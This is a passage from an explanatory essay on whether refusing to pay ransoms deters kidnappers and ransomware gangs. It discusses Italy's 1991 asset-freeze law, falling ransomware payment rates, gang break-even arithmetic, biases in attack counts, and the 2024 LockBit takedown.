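Ransom insurance makes paying easier for the policyholder, and a kidnapper who knows about the policy may ask for more. But insurers can also insist on guards, safer routes and professional negotiators who hold ransoms down. Comparing insured and uninsured travellers would not isolate these effects, because people buy such insurance when they expect to be in danger.

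In 1991 Italy passed a law that allowed the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim's family, so that the family could not pay a ransom even if it wanted to. Kidnapping for ransom did become rare, but it had already fallen a long way from its peak in the late 1970s, and the police were pursuing the gangs throughout. The law also gave families a reason not to report a kidnapping. The fall in recorded cases therefore fits the theory that an inability to pay deters kidnappers, but it doesn't show how much the law contributed.

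### Ransomware

Ransomware gangs break into an organisation's computers and encrypt its files, steal them, or both. They then demand payment to unlock the files or keep them private. Threatening to publish stolen files closely resembles the boss's threat, and with thousands of victims, ransomware provides far more data than kidnapping does.

Coveware, which negotiates with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims, reported that 85% of the victims it dealt with paid in the first quarter of 2019. By the third quarter of 2025, only 23% paid, and 19% did when the gang had only stolen data. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated total ransomware payments at around $1.2 billion in 2023 and a little over $800 million in 2025. Yet the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by about half in 2025.

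Gangs have evidently not given up as more victims refuse to pay, and the formula for giving in shows why a payment rate of 23% may still be far too high to deter them. If an attack costs a gang $10,000 and a successful one brings in $100,000, the gang profits if more than 10% of victims pay. The boss would need only 4.8%. The decline from 85% to 23% reduces the profit from each attempt, but it doesn't stop the attempts until the rate falls below the gang's break-even point. Gangs may even attack more often to make up for lost income.

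The attack counts are less reliable than they look. Gangs usually publish the names of victims who haven't paid, so the lists grow when more victims refuse. If gangs attack 1,000 organisations, they might list 600 when 40% pay and 770 when 23% pay, an increase of 28% with no extra attacks. Gangs may also invent victims or list old ones again to look more dangerous.

Coveware's rate has the opposite gap, because it covers only organisations that sought outside help. It omits those that restored their files and ignored the demand, and those that paid quietly on the first day. Coveware's clients may also have changed since 2019. The long decline is too large to dismiss, but the rate among all victims could be well above or below 23%.

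The reason victims stopped paying also matters. An organisation with good backups loses little by refusing, so its refusal is not evidence that targets will refuse when doing so would ruin them. Insurers have encouraged this kind of preparation by requiring backups and better security before they sell a policy. Insurance that covers the ransom itself can instead encourage payment, because it reduces what the victim has to pay.

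Police action also makes it harder to tell how payments and attacks affect each other. In February 2024, police forces from several countries took over the website and servers of LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware gangs. Such an operation can reduce payments by disrupting the gang and making victims doubt that it will keep its promises. It may also scatter the gang's members into smaller groups that attack more often. Attacks could therefore rise while payments fall, without either change causing the other.

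To measure how much refusing to pay deters attacks, researchers would need to compare similar organisations that differ only in whether gangs expect them to pay. A ban on ransom payments that covered only some organisations could provide such a comparison, if gangs knew about the ban and expected organisations to obey it. But attacks might move to organisations outside the ban, so researchers would have to count those too before concluding that refusal had reduced the total.
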